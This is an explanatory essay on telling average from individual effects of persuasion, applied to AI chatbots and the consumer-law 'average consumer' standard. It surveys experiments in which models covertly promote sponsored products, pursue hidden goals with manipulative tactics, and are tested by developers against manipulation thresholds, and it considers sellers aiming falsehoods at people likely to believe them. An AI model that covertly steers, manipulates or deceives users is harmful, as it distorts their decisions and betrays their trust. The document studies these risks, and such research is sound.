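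A and P buy with the opening, so A + P = 30%. A and D buy without it, so A + D = 30%. P and D are therefore equal, and each is 30% − A. The trial does not measure A, which could be anything from 0 to 30%, so P and D could also be anything in that range. The opening might affect nobody, or it might persuade 30% of customers and deter another 30%, while the remaining 40% never buy.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives general limits of this kind for the share of people whom a change makes worse off. For unwanted purchases, if the purchase rate is r₁ with the message and r₀ without it, the share of people persuaded is at least the larger of 0 and r₁ − r₀, and at most the smaller of r₁ and 1 − r₀. Kallus proves that these limits are the tightest the two rates allow, so a larger trial would not narrow them. Kallus concludes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be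 called 'harmless.'"

Information about the customers can narrow the range. Suppose half the customers are new and half are returning. The opening raises the purchase rate from 20% to 40% among new customers and lowers it from 40% to 20% among returning customers. The overall rate is still 30% in both conditions, but the opening must have changed the minds of at least a fifth of the new customers in favour of buying. That is 10% of all customers, so the range becomes 10% to 30%.

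The top of the range is probably unrealistic for payment insurance, because it requires that nobody would buy both with and without the opening. The trial can neither confirm nor refute that judgement about insurance buyers. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the same point about patients, that the data do not show where in the range the true value lies. Patients who only want the best expected result can choose a treatment from trial data without knowing that value, but it matters to those who also care whether a different treatment would have left them better off.

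### What researchers can estimate instead

The most common approach is to estimate effects by subgroup. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines the conditional average treatment effect as the average effect among people who share certain recorded traits. To estimate it in a trial, researchers record the traits before anyone sees the message, then compare people who get the message with people who don't within each subgroup. Holland recommends this as a partial check on whether an effect is the same for everyone. If the effect differs between subgroups, it is not the same for everyone, but similar subgroup effects don't prove that it is, because people could still vary within each subgroup.

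Comparing a message's effect between subgroups takes many more participants than measuring its overall effect. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the comparison combines four averages, one for each subgroup with and without the message, and that their uncertainties add up. The smallest of the four samples therefore limits the precision. By that formula, if two subgroups are equally large and their outcomes equally variable, detecting a difference as big as the overall effect takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. If one subgroup is only 2% of the sample, it takes about fifty times as many. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) also finds that subgroup comparisons within medical trials are most precise when the subgroups are about equal in size.

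*The Reach of Treatment Effects* (2026) describes a newer method for estimating how far an effect reaches. It puts an upper limit on the share of the sample in the largest neighbourhood of similar participants in which the treatment affected nobody. A tester might learn, for example, that this neighbourhood contains no more than 80% of customers. The limit is informative only if larger neighbourhoods contain enough people with large enough effects, so the method could easily miss a few affected people scattered across the sample.

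Researchers can also compare upper quantiles, such as the spending level that only the top 5% of customers exceed. The outcome must have many possible values, such as the amount spent, because a yes-or-no purchase has no meaningful top 5%. If the level rises from 200 to 300 euros with the message, heavy spending has increased. But the heavy spenders in the two groups may be different kinds of people. If a message made one customer spend 200 euros instead of 100 and another 100 instead of 200, every quantile would stay the same even though both customers had changed their behaviour.

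Researchers can study one person by repeating the trial, with the message on some occasions and without it on others. Holland sets out two assumptions this requires: the person's response must not depend on when the trial takes place, and one exposure must not affect the next response. These assumptions are plausible for a light switch but don't fit Carla very well, since she was in a hurry that evening but might not be the next morning, and once she has bought the insurance she has no reason to buy it again. Repeated trials are better suited to small, frequent decisions, such as clicking on a recommendation or buying extras in a game.

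Even there, an earlier message may continue to influence people, some more than others. *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (2026) used simulated trials to test whether researchers could detect such a difference between subgroups. With 60 participants, they had roughly a 42% to 60% chance of detecting even the largest difference reported for that sample size.

### False findings from searching many groups

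Testing every available trait to find out which customers an opening affects can produce false alarms. Suppose the opening affects no one and a researcher tests it in twenty separate subgroups, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher then reports only the subgroup with the striking result, that subgroup will look vulnerable to readers when it isn't.

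The inequality about matching can mislead in a similar way, because it applies to random error too. If three openings have no effect on purchases, and the estimates for each customer type are typically off by about 3 points, the best-looking opening for each type would appear to raise purchases by about 2.5 points on average, because the researcher picked the highest estimate. A company or a regulator could then wrongly conclude that the company's personalisation works.

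The usual remedy is to find the best match for each person in one part of the data and measure the gain in another. Li and Brunskill show that the result can still depend on how the data are split. They used a trial in which 647 patients with chronic depression received a drug, psychotherapy or both. Earlier analyses had found no benefit from choosing the treatment individually, but a method that splits the data once showed a significant benefit in 8% of random splits. Li and Brunskill also altered data from a job-training trial so that choosing by age would help, and the same method missed this benefit in 11% of splits. Their own test averages over many splits and uses each record in turn for learning and for checking. It found no significant benefit for the depression patients and a gain of about $10 a week in the altered job-training data.

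More complicated search methods do not always do better. *Subgroup analysis methods for time-to-event outcomes in heterogeneous randomized controlled trials* (2024) compared several methods on simulated trials of 500 patients, and testing one trait at a time was among the most powerful when differences were small or moderate. But a chatbot that combines many weak signals may create groups that no single trait identifies, and this simple method could miss them.

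*Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) recommends using the overall effect as the best estimate for any subgroup until there is strong evidence of a difference. This default is sensible for a drug that doctors give to everyone with a disease, but weaker for a message that software sends only to people it predicts will respond, because those people are not representative of all customers.

### When a court needs these numbers

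In *Interflora v Marks and Spencer* (2014), the English Court of Appeal described the average consumer as a normative standard, created to balance consumer protection against free trade, and not a mathematical average. The case was a trademark dispute over advertisements for Marks and Spencer's flower delivery that appeared when people searched online for its competitor Interflora. Marks and Spencer argued that the trial judge should not have asked what proportion of the public was confused, because the average consumer is a single hypothetical person who is either misled or not. The Court of Appeal saw no reason in principle why a judge could not also consider the effect on a significant number of the people addressed.

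Average effects would therefore not show that a judge was wrong to find an advertisement misleading, and a large effect does not make a message unlawful. An honest price cut might increase sales more than any of the chatbot's openings, but it would not impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

The arithmetic matters when a court asks what a practice is likely to do, as it may after *Compass Banca*, which requires that a distortion be "duly established". In Britain, according to a law report by ICLR (2019), the High Court accepted that the Advertising Standards Authority could use empirical research to determine how much the average consumer knows. The test for material distortion is whether the consumer would have decided differently without the practice, so it compares the same two outcomes as τ.

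Suppose the lender shows the court a trial in which the redundancy opening left insurance sales unchanged at 30%. The judge could conclude that the opening did not increase total sales, but not that it changed no customer's decision. If a regulator instead shows that the opening raised sales from 10% to 11%, the judge still does not know whether it affected every customer slightly or one in fifty strongly. If it affected only one in fifty, the typical customer did not react at all, and the judge would have to decide whether 2% of customers is a significant number.

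## What experiments show about AI persuasion tailored to the individual

The 8-percentage-point gain from matching the lender's chatbot's openings to its customers was an invented figure. Researchers who test real AI systems measure two effects. The total effect is how much people's choices or opinions change when they talk to the system, compared with a neutral conversation or none. The gain from tailoring is how much more they change when the system uses information about the individual than when the same system doesn't. A chatbot whose sales pitch works equally well on everybody can have a large total effect with no gain from tailoring. It poses less of a problem for the average-consumer standard, because a pitch that works on everybody works on typical people too.

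### Chatbots that sell

The experiments closest to consumer law date from 2026 and mostly measure total effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them. The researchers told three other versions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

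| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the share of books participants named as promoted that were actually promoted, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

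Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each version, and the differences were not significant. People the chatbot had steered therefore seemed to value their books about as much as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three versions in which the chatbot tried to persuade people, but most people stood by their choice. That would not settle the legal question of whether the practice impaired people's ability to make an informed decision enough to change what they chose.

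The experiment does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the sponsored books were chosen at random rather than matched to readers. The chatbot described sponsored books in personal terms far more often than other books. Readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations where it did so, by 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 3.8 to 19.8. But the experiment did not control when the chatbot personalised its descriptions. A reader who talks freely about their tastes gives it more to work with and may also be easier to persuade. Sponsored choices were more strongly associated with hedged or flat descriptions of the other books than with personalisation.

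The lender's chatbot also has a real counterpart. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent that Tannenbaum's company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. In one stage of training, the company used pairs of replies from similar points in conversations to teach the model to prefer the reply followed by a step towards buying over the one followed by a stall or an exit. From May to September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools, or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, the comparison also included human sales staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (5.1% to 14.9%) compared with no agent, including visitors who never opened the chat. Among visitors who wrote to the agent, the share who bought, booked or became a sales lead was 21.6% higher with Javo than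 with GPT-5.2.

The 10.0% is a total effect. The 21.6% compares Javo, which the company built on an open model called Qwen3-32B, with a different model, so it reflects any difference between the underlying models as well as the sales training. Some of the 21.6% could come from reading individual customers better, but the trial cannot separate that from better salesmanship in general, because no group of visitors used a version of Javo that ignored what they wrote.

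In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to help, a second had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of established psychological tactics.

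In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, they did so in 28% of cases according to the results section but 36% according to the abstract, so the size of the difference is somewhat unclear. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative agents and 13% with the neutral one. These differences reflect the total effect of giving an agent a hidden aim. Adding psychological tactics did not increase the rate of harmful choices, so the model could apparently mislead people without them. More than three quarters of participants in every group still considered their agent helpful.

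### Experiments in which tailoring helped

There is less evidence on how much tailoring adds to AI persuasion than public discussion suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) made an early case for tailoring in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In experiments with 1,788 participants in total, they used ChatGPT and a predecessor to write advertisements and appeals for particular psychological types, such as an iPhone advertisement for outgoing people. They ran 33 tests of whether people responded better to messages that fitted their own type. Thirty results were in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant.

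Most of these tests compared messages that matched a person with mismatched ones. A seller who knows nothing about an outgoing customer would send a general advertisement, not one written for shy people. The difference between matched and mismatched messages can therefore be larger than the gain from tailoring.

Only the final experiment compared personalised and generic advertisements. Matz and colleagues invited back earlier participants, whose personalities they already knew, and showed 297 of them both kinds of advertisement for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers. Counting only the advertisement each person saw first, people were willing to pay $117 more for the trip after the personalised version. The difference for the sneakers was about $5 and not significant. When the researchers compared each person's answers to the two versions, the difference for Rome fell by half to $58.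 Participants chose these amounts on a slider and didn't buy anything, so they may have chosen more than they would actually spend.

Later experiments also had mixed results. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), intention to buy averaged 4.14 on a rating scale when AI-written advertisements matched people's openness to new experience and 3.69 when they did not. Advertisements matched to people's neuroticism scored lower than unmatched ones (3.77 against 4.15), though that difference could easily be chance. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals brought in more than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than both personalised and generic ones.

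The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 participants each argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, in short written debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

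That figure combines two changes, since an AI replaced the human and also received personal details. Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that was not significant. Comparing the two AI conditions isolates the effect of tailoring, which raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 divided by 1.219). The original article reported this gain as significant (P = 0.04), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if tailoring did nothing.

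In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected increase in the odds is still large, at 48.7%, but its confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The researchers now write that this comparison alone cannot conclusively establish an advantage from personalisation.

### Experiments in which tailoring added little

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with generic ones. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Some participants received a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, others received a generic message, and others received a message tailored to incorrect facts about them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with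 a control group.

| Issue | Wrongly tailored | Correctly tailored | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

Correctly tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than the generic message on any issue, and they were significantly less persuasive on China and NATO. The overall difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). Giving GPT-4 more facts about the recipient did not help either. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that this result does not rule out effective personalised persuasion by AI, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

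*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, one about immigration and one about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and views, a six-turn conversation, or a "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller gain.

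The experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) were big enough to find a smaller gain. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
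- They trained the model on conversations that came with participants' opinions, reasons and personal details.
- They trained a second model, using the same kinds of information, to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent the participant that reply.

The last method resembles the lender's because it learns from earlier conversations what works on whom. On a 100-point scale, the untailored effect was 8.5 points, and tailoring added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) across all three methods. It added no more than 1 point in any study. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

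### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because all of them are compatible with a small average gain in political persuasion. The debate experiment estimates the gain from tailoring so imprecisely that a very small gain fits its data, and Argyle and colleagues could not have reliably detected the 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found. It is less clear that the gain is small for products, where the evidence is mostly modest experiments with ratings and imagined prices.

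The studies' results may differ because the models were given different kinds of information about people, but two findings count against this explanation. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 demographic and political facts, whereas Matz and colleagues used personality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that tailoring needs richer psychological information, such as personality, to be effective. But the later Hackenburg experiments gave models participants' own explanations of their opinions, which are more relevant than either, and the gain was still under a point. Salvi and colleagues also got their large, uncertain estimate from ordinary demographics.

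The quality of the untailored message probably matters more. Tailoring can add less to a message that is already good. For the generic Rome advertisement, Matz and colleagues only asked ChatGPT to write a short ad, whereas Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 act as an expert in persuasion and follow a set of steps to produce the strongest message it could. In the debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the person may have been more important. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to use facts. When a model makes that many claims, predicting which of them will impress a particular listener matters less.

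Tailoring may also work better for some topics than others. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip can be personalised more meaningfully than a pair of shoes, and their advertisements offered Rome's history to curious people and its nightlife to outgoing ones. People want different things from a holiday, but they may differ less in what they consider a good argument for sanctions on China. If so, political experiments could understate what a seller gains from tailoring. None of the experiments described here measures that gain for products on the scale of the largest political experiments.

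In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even the "untailored" model read each participant's replies and could answer that person's objections. The lender's chatbot learns about Anna in the same way, from what she types. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a model gains from additional information about a person, on top of whatever it gains from reading and answering that person's replies.

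Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation moved opinions more than a static message from the same model, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage could come from adapting to the person, but a nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments than a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, possibly because their conversations were short and limited to six turns.

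Finally, the studies differ in what they measured. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on how persuasive people considered an advertisement than on what they would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise reports an effect on ratings, with people judging real political advertisements from Facebook more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personalities. An effect on ratings may not extend to decisions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Consumer law is concerned with decisions, so a study of ratings is fairly weak evidence for its purposes.

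### If people respond alike

If the political results carry over to selling, and people respond to persuasion in much the same way, an opening that works on Anna also works on the typical borrower. A judge who considers only the typical borrower will then usually be right about Anna. If the chatbot's knowledge of Anna adds less than a point to its persuasiveness, ignoring that knowledge makes the judge only slightly less accurate. Replacing the average-consumer standard with a test for each individual would then correct a very small error but make the law much less predictable.

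Hackenburg and Margetts summarise earlier research on political persuasion, which found that messages sway people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits. Argyle and colleagues compare their findings with the work of the political scientist Alexander Coppock, which suggests that good information generally persuades people by small but lasting amounts, provided there are no strong cues about the sender's group. On this view, the quality of an argument matters more than tailoring it to the listener.

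Argyle and colleagues also divided their participants by initial opinion. Within each group, the four kinds of persuasion generally had similar effects. But each combination of opinion and treatment had between 49 and 166 people, so the comparison could miss fairly large differences.

The bookshop experiment also supports this reply. A chatbot that knew nothing about its users in advance promoted books that researchers had picked at random, and the share of sponsored choices was 39 percentage points higher than with the search page. A test based on averages would easily detect that effect. The best-documented danger in AI selling so far is hidden promotion that works on most people, and a court could deal with much of it without asking how susceptible any individual was.

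Research by Tappin and colleagues is a partial exception to the claim that people respond alike. Hackenburg and Margetts call it the most extensive evaluation of political microtargeting to date and report that targeting had a significant advantage over other strategies, though the advantage depended on the issue. Tappin and colleagues tested messages beforehand and used machine learning to select those that worked better on particular demographic groups. A seller with millions of past conversations can also measure what appeals to people with particular traits, instead of relying on a language model to infer it from a list of those traits.

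A small gain from tailoring does not by itself show that people respond alike, since the gain also depends on how well the persuader knows them. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The same argument may work best for everyone, GPT-4 may have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately, or its training may have led it to reduce each group to a stereotype. In the last two cases, people could differ a good deal in what persuades them without GPT-4 being able to exploit those differences. Later models may be better at this. The experiments with the clearest results against tailoring used models from before mid-2025, which newer ones have long overtaken.

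The results for wrongly tailored messages suggest that people do differ in what persuades them. On NATO, messages tailored to the wrong facts moved opinion by 1 point, while correctly tailored ones moved it by nearly 6. The mismatched donation appeals failed too. However, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* offers the simpler explanation that people find a message irrelevant when it seems to address someone else. That would show how a message can fail to persuade a particular person, which is easier than finding one that does persuade them.

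### Rare responses and targeted falsehoods

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring produced an average gain of 0.43 points. This could mean that tailoring moved everyone by about 0.4 points, or that it moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else. A judge applying the average-consumer standard could safely ignore the gain in the first case but not in the second.

Sabour and colleagues looked for traits that made people more likely to choose harmful options. In the financial problems, people with lower self-esteem chose them more often (P = 0.03). Unemployed people and people who trusted AI more also seemed more susceptible, but the evidence was weaker (P = 0.08 and 0.09). In the emotional problems, people who attached more importance to reciprocity and social norms made better choices (P = 0.008), while more emotionally reactive people may have made worse ones (P = 0.08).

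These are leads for further research more than findings. The 233 participants were divided among two kinds of problem and three agents, leaving only about 39 in each group, and testing several traits increases the risk of a false positive. The trial also rightly excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, but this removed some of the people whom the UCPD's rule on vulnerable consumers protects. Tannenbaum's trial left out sites selling age-restricted products, and on financial advice sites the agent could only explain services and book consultations. Both trials therefore provide the least evidence about the people and products for which a rare strong response would be most worrying.

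A seller might also tell falsehoods only to people likely to believe them. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations in their experiments and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the models had no way to direct false claims only at people who would believe them. People who knew better heard false claims too and presumably discounted them, which would lower the average effect. *Sensed but Not Told* describes a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with people's topic knowledge, involvement and existing opinion, so it seems a dishonest seller could exploit these differences.

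None of the experiments described here tested a system that sends a false claim only to people who are unlikely to recognise it as false. Such a system would still expose a weakness in the average-consumer standard. A judge might conclude that a reasonably well-informed person would have seen through the claim, even though the seller had made sure that no such person received it. Complaints would also be less likely, because the people best able to recognise the falsehood would never hear it.

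### Repeated conversations

The book buyers in the shopping experiment took about 11 minutes, and most of the political experiments lasted a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. A shopping assistant could talk to the same customer every week and remember what they said.

In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this. They had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the model received no information about the person, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a detailed questionnaire. The trial measures the gain from personalisation, though for a model that gave advice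 and wasn't used to sell anything.

Personalisation produced no gain on most measures. Participants felt closer to the model as the days passed and considered it more competent and useful, equally so with all three versions. They noticed the personalisation, so the lack of gain was not due to a failure to personalise. On the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalised versions. The version with memory had nothing to remember at that point, only instructions to personalise, so the instructions may have put people off. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group. The trial was designed to detect moderately small effects and could have missed very small ones.

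After the fifth conversation, participants did a task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household item. The personalised versions did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions. People who had used the version with memory accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group (P = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. It could be a false positive, or familiarity may make people less critical of advice that sounds reasonable.

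Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often participants revealed something about themselves. Disclosures increased over the five days in every group, and faster with the version that had memory (P = 0.011, again exploratory), though participants did not report being more open with it. If the result holds up, people may give a system with memory more material for tailoring without realising it.

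## How AI developers and regulators measure persuasive power

Academic researchers ran most of the experiments on tailoring, to learn how persuasion works. AI developers run similar experiments before releasing a model, to decide whether it manipulates people well enough to need extra safeguards. These tests also apply a population-level standard, so they obscure differences between people, much as a judge does by imagining the average consumer.

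### From recruitment to a single figure

Suppose the company that supplies the lender's AI model wants to test it on people like Anna, Ben and Carla. A typical test has six steps, and differences between people can disappear at each step.

1. The developer recruits participants, usually through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Carla bought the insurance because she was tired and wanted to finish. As a paid participant she can choose a convenient time and has a reason to pay attention, so her haste may be gone before the test begins.
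2. Participants state an opinion or preference, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Two people who answer 40 look identical, even if one has held that view for years and the other has just made it up.
3. They talk to the model, which has the same instructions for everybody and usually no information about the participant. It can use Anna's fear of redundancy only if she mentions it.
4. Participants answer the question again. The developer may turn each change into a yes or a no, for instance by checking who crossed the midpoint. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 then counts as persuaded, and someone who moves from 5 to 45 does not.
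5. The developer averages the results. People whom the model put off either cancel out people it persuaded or count the same as people it left unmoved.
6. The developer compares the average with that of people who read a leaflet or talked to a human, or with a risk threshold. If the model and the leaflet persuade equally many people, the model seems to add nothing, even if each persuaded different people.

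### Google DeepMind's test of 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, in nine experiments about public policy, investment or health.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. One group turned over cards with arguments for one side. The second talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting one of two investment funds, but was told not to deceive anyone. The third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal and was told to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

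In the policy experiments, participants gave their view on a proposal such as live facial recognition for the police, and could later donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. Investors divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real extra dollar on their choice. In the health experiments, people chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers told participants afterwards that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

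A belief counted as strengthened if the participant moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, and as flipped if the participant crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards promoted. The table shows the percentage of participants whose beliefs were strengthened, among those who began neutral or on the promoted side, and the percentage whose beliefs flipped, among those who began on the other side. The percentages were calculated from the study's counts.

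| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model with a goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
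| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was much more effective than the cards at changing investment choices, and both versions of the model led significantly more people to stake money. Gemini changed policy views less, and the difference in donations was not significant. In the health experiments, the version without manipulative tactics strengthened significantly fewer preferences than the cards did.

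Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For strengthened investment choices, the odds ratio between the model with tactics and the cards is 4.76, but in percentage terms the model strengthened only about three times as many choices as the cards did.

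The cards used for comparison were also one-sided persuasion, and no group went without persuasion, so the results show how much better the model did than the cards, not how much it changed people in total. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the cards in the health experiments worked unusually well because they looked like reviews from other users. The model's safety training on health topics may also have made it duller, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there.

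Even with its poor health result, the model could also have had strong effects on individuals. Among people who began on the other side, 46% switched after reading the cards and 41% after talking to the model without tactics. By the same arithmetic as in the insurance trial with no change in sales, the share who would switch with the model but not with the cards could be anywhere from 0% to 41%.

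Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. The researchers conclude that a test in one country may not predict results in another. This conclusion is sensible, but each comparison pools people who talked to the model with people who read cards. If Indian participants donated more often in both conditions, the countries would differ even if the model had the same effect in each.

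The study has no similar breakdown by personal traits, although the researchers collected data on some. After the task, they asked all participants about their familiarity with AI and attitude to it. Participants in the investment experiments also answered questions about financial literacy and risk-taking, and those in the health experiments about how much attention they paid to their health. The published results don't show whether the 65% who flipped their investment choice were mostly people who knew little about investing. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable groups to future work.

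### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it, whether or not manipulation caused the change. They associate propensity with harm from the process, because manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning even if it fails, and efficacy with harm from the outcome. Consumer law makes a similar distinction between undue influence, which concerns how a trader applies pressure, and material distortion, which concerns what the consumer decides.

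To estimate propensity, another language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal, and in 30.3% from the model told to manipulate. Yet the model told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing policy views or behaviour. Across all three subjects, it did significantly better than the other in only three of twelve comparisons.

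Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting it.

Counting tactics is also difficult. The automated reader was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on harder ones, where human readers barely agreed with each other.

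Even a perfect count of the listed tactics would probably miss what the lender's chatbot does. The definition of an appeal to fear covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so Anna's redundancy figures, which are accurate, would not count. No tactic on the list resembles offering a quick button to someone who is tired. A reader who sees only the words also cannot tell that the chatbot chose them because they would work on this customer.

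Other researchers measure whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion, which requires no human participants. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google had approved Gemini 3 Pro for release a few months earlier, after testing how effectively it could persuade.

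### The thresholds developers use

Google made that decision under the version that preceded its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework sets "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September of that year. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this is reasonably likely to result in additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

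Google sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level to provide an early warning. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and decides how to respond. It may raise the alert threshold if the risk still seems acceptable.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of the model's persuasive power. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through the research platform Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it used manipulative tactics more often. Google based its decision mainly on how effective the model was, concluded that the results were far below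 the alert thresholds, and judged the model acceptable for release.

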